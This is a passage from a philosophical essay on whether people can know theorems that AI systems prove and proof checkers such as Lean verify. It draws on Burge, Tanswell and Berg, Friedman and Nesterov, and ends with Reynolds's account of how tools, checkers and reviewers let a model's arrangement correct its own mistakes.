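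Burge held that experience can defeat some a priori warrant, as *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) points out. News of the kernel bug could therefore take away someone's warrant for believing a Lean theorem, even if experience had never been part of that warrant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that Burge later came to see his purely a priori view of testimony as a large mistake, because perceiving the words contributes at least a little to the hearer's warrant. This seems to undermine his reply to Tymoczko too, since people have to read a computer's output. Tymoczko was probably right that relying on that output has an empirical element, but so does a mathematician's reliance on someone else's theorem in a journal.

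Burge's general reason for trusting testimony is hard to extend to a language model. He argued that words indicate thought, that thought indicates a rational source, and that we can rely on rational sources to present the truth. A base model produces fluent words because such words are typical, so fluency is no longer good evidence that a source has worked the matter out. A proof checker, however, carries out steps that its designers understood and chose because they preserve truth. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* argues along these lines that people can get a priori knowledge from a model nobody understands if such a checker tests its proofs.

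Tanswell and Berg doubt that a good track record can be enough for mathematics. They compare an AI's proofs to the Miller–Rabin test for primes. The test can be less likely to fail than a long traditional proof, but mathematicians don't count it as a proof. Tanswell and Berg also adapt a puzzle by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Saul Kripke. A model learns from finitely many examples, which always fit more than one rule. So no list of past successes would rule out that it had learned a version of addition in which 2 + 2 is 5 on line 1,389 of a proof and 4 everywhere else.

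That is a good argument against trusting a model's unchecked output, but a weak one against trusting a checked proof. If a person has written the formal statement, a working kernel will reject 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389 as it would anywhere else. Tanswell and Berg answer that the model may also translate the statement and could get it wrong. That is true, but a person can check a statement far more easily than a proof.

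Their practical argument against having people check the proofs is stronger. People are bad at staying alert for rare errors, and a model's mistakes can turn up in routine passages where no competent mathematician would make one. As models improve, readers will find fewer errors and probably stop looking carefully, so the remaining errors will be more likely to get through.

### Belief on authority

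Mathematicians took up these questions after AI systems began to publish theorems faster than anyone could read them. In Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman accepts claims that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". By the standard he recommends, he doesn't know OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Friedman takes this standard from Descartes, who proposed accepting nothing until one has tried to doubt it and failed. Friedman's example is the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to picture a third point soon sees why there can't be one. He also draws on Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. Lean can fill the sceptic's role, and neither fatigue nor persuasive wording affects its checks. But when Lean rules out a third point,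 the reader still hasn't tried to picture one.

Friedman is right that a certificate doesn't give the reader this experience. Still, relying on a kernel differs from relying on most authorities, since anyone can rerun it or write another one, and its result doesn't depend on who submitted the proof. Friedman's standard is also much stricter than the ordinary one, and it works better as a rule for doing mathematics than as a definition of knowledge. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages that no single person can survey, according to Tanswell and Berg, so by his standard hardly anyone would know that it is true.

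Whether someone has to understand a proof for it to count as one depends on the definition of a proof. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, starts from David Hilbert's definition, in which a proof is a finite list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, $A$ and "if $A$ then this statement". This definition doesn't mention a reader, so taken literally, it means that a correct formal proof by an AI counts as a proof even if nobody ever understands it.

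Nesterov compares this with the definition of an algorithm. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church made that notion exact, and people now readily call something a program if it runs, whether or not they understand it. A neural network that beats grandmasters is still a chess program, even though nobody can point to the chess insight in its matrices. So we might expect mathematicians to treat proofs the same way.

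But Nesterov doubts that Hilbert's definition ever described mathematical practice. It let mathematicians boast that their truths were completely objective, unlike those of the natural sciences, which depend on trusting that someone did an experiment correctly. He calls this "a convenient lie", because to his knowledge nobody has ever submitted an article whose proofs strictly follow Hilbert's system. That seems right about journal articles. The large Lean proofs of 2026 come much closer to what Hilbert described, but they are too long for people to read.

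Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, generalising and using it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. They call the release "industrial pollution" because so many unread papers use up limited human attention. They also raise the problem of a regress with an epigraph from Imre Lakatos, who asks how we know that proof checking is always accurate.

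They are right that attention is scarce, but this is partly an argument for proof checkers. Refereeing a paper helps with that paper, while finding and fixing a kernel bug improves every later check. This work is also a social process, and it exposed the false Collatz disproof within three days. As for the regress, nobody can check every checker without relying on something. Buzzard, whom Tanswell and Berg quote, answers that "you can choose your level of paranoia" and run as many further checks as you like. DeMillo and Lipton's point holds better for what a kernel can't check, such as whether a theorem is worth knowing or what one can do with it.

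### What understanding adds

A computer can show that 3 divides 2,147,483,649 by doing the division. We can also see why it does. The number is $2^{31}+1$, and 2 is one less than 3, so powers of 2 are alternately one less and one more than a multiple of 3:

$$2 = 3-1,\quad 4 = 3+1,\quad 8 = 9-1,\quad 16 = 15+1,\ \dots$$

Every odd power of 2 is one less than a multiple of 3, so adding 1 gives a multiple of 3. This explanation hardly makes us more certain about this number, because the division had already shown that it is a multiple of 3. But the explanation also applies to $2^{33}+1$, $2^{35}+1$ and infinitely many others, and it suggests checking whether odd powers of 4 are one less than a multiple of 5, or odd powers of 6 one less than a multiple of 7.

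Someone can be certain without any of this. A computer search through the possible 16-clue puzzles proved that a standard Sudoku needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution. Tanswell and Berg note that the search doesn't explain why the number is 17, but they think it would be hard to find anyone who still wants to look for an error in it. It would be strange to deny that people know the minimum is 17.

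Many mathematicians nevertheless want more than answers. On Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?*, Emily Riehl said that an oracle that could tell true theorems from false ones wouldn't satisfy them, and that people get almost as much praise for a new proof of an old theorem as for a new theorem. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding". In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Terence Tao worries that a machine's proof can pass every check and still lack the insights people gain by working on a proof.

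Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) recounts that Isaac Newton made the same complaint about Descartes's method of turning curves into equations. Newton found the algebra "so tedious and entangled as to produce nausea" and thought that people who worked this way couldn't understand what they were doing. He was too pessimistic, since mathematicians got used to algebra and developed intuitions about it. The same could happen with AI proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers, they could use them to do many new things. András Juhász argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be more public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries.

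Someone who understands a theorem is also more likely to notice when its formal version is too weak or means something different, errors that a kernel doesn't detect. Although understanding isn't necessary for knowing that a formal statement has a proof, it helps people know that they have the right statement.

### Inherited and live correction

Readers have different reasons to believe a model on its own, a model that can run programs and a model whose proofs have to pass a kernel, even though all three may contain the same network. Reynolds therefore thinks we should assess the "arrangement", his term for the model together with the prompt, records, tools, checkers and reviewers that are active for a particular task. A database that the model could have searched but didn't isn't part of the arrangement, because it can't correct the answer. We also can't include all of human science, because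 then every chatbot would get credit for it.

Reynolds distinguishes two ways for facts to influence a model's output. The first is inherited correction, in which past writers corrected one another and their corrections can survive in the training text and shape what the model says. The second is live correction, which requires a way for a new mistake to be discovered now and change the answer. Suppose a model's training text ends in October 2026 and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes out in November. The model will say that nobody has proved the hypothesis, which was true in October. It can't learn of the proof from the century of careful writing in its training text, but it could find it with a search.

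What a model inherits from human writing is also only as reliable as the corrections that writing went through. Propaganda can leave as lasting a record as a scientific literature, but its writers revised it to be more persuasive, and a model trained on it inherits the effects of those revisions.

For an arrangement to be able to correct its own new mistakes, Reynolds requires five things. We can illustrate them with a model that writes proofs for a kernel to check:

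1. The relevant facts reach the arrangement. Here the kernel receives the whole proof, and no measurement of the physical world is needed.
2. Something in the arrangement can register a mistake, as when the kernel finds that a step doesn't follow.
3. The check doesn't simply repeat the mistake. The kernel applies its rules however plausible the model found the step.
4. The error is specific enough to act on, for example because Lean reports the line.
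5. The arrangement can act on it in time, by repairing the proof or withholding it.

A thermometer whose alarm correctly reports a fault, but whose owners ignore every alert, has the first four and lacks the last.

The third is the hardest to judge when one language model checks another. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000, and two checkers each judge 90% of the answers correctly. The first checker accepts 60 of the wrong answers and rejects 40 right ones, while the second accepts 10 wrong answers and rejects 90 right ones. They are equally accurate, but the first misses six times as many mistakes. Reynolds therefore wants researchers to measure how often a checker repeats the other model's mistakes, as well as how often it rejects good answers. The mathematician Najib Idrissi asks two or three other models to find faults in a promising argument and then reads it critically himself.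 In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), he says that the models' objections save time but their agreement doesn't settle anything, partly because their errors aren't independent.

While a model is being trained on a proof checker's verdicts, the checker can find new mistakes and the model can change in response. The results of that training may be very good, since the checker was stricter than most human readers, but they can't reveal a mistake in a proof the model writes later without the checker. Similarly, if a user points out an error in a chat and the model fixes it, the next conversation starts without the fix unless the system saves it.

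### Which tools should help with which tasks

If Reynolds is right, each addition to a model should help mainly with tasks that need what it supplies. His main predictions are these:

| Addition | Should help with | Should leave mostly unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Searching records | Recent or well-documented facts, exact quotations and references | Questions that need a new observation or experiment |
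| Running code or using a calculator | Calculations, and programs the model can test and revise | Errors from choosing the wrong tool, old data or incomplete tests |
| Taking the most common of several answers | Inconsistent reasoning | Mistakes that the answers share |
| Images or sensor data | Recognising what is there | Precise measurement |
| Training on human ratings | Conversation | Accuracy, where the raters have no evidence of their own |

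He expects a model without tools to preserve general patterns better than particulars. It can learn what citations in a field look like and still invent the authors, so a search should help especially with particulars.

There is little evidence yet for Reynolds's account. He cites research in which retrieval made models invent less in conversation, and other work in which models described objects that weren't in the images they were given. Both findings fit his account, but they would also fit many simpler ones. His best proposed experiment would give a medical system a record search, a measuring tool, both or neither. Some questions would be about recommendations in published guidelines, and others would require a current measurement of a patient. If the record search helped equally with both kinds, that would count against his account. Neither this experiment nor his proposed comparison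 of checkers has results yet. He ran the planned analysis on simulated data, but as he says, this can only test the analysis, because he chose how to generate the data.

Reynolds considers the objection that a chatbot's output is fiction and shouldn't be judged as a report about the world. He replies that the same words can be right in a game of make-believe and false in a news article, so we have to say which use we are assessing. Another objection is that where an arrangement begins and ends depends on people's interests. He accepts this but thinks it harmless if researchers fix the task and the boundary before they see the results, because their interests then affect which question they ask but not the answer.

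Reynolds has a harder time answering someone who thinks that tools help simply by supplying relevant information. This theory is much simpler than his and makes the same prediction about the medical experiment. If "information" covers everything the system uses, the theory fits any result, and Reynolds's complaint that it then explains nothing is fair. But a stricter version, which counts only the information available at the start, is a real competitor. Reynolds says his account fails if that version predicts results for new combinations of tools and tasks equally well, and nobody yet knows whether it does.

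Finally, a follower of Goldman could say that this is only reliability with a more careful description of the process. Reynolds agrees that the two views can reach the same verdict. He thinks his account adds a way to choose the description in advance, based on how the parts of the arrangement check one another, which would help solve the generality problem. With the Collatz file, that would have meant asking who had written it, whether its code could bypass Lean's usual checks, and whether either kernel had a known bug. People already knew of the bug in nanoda by then.
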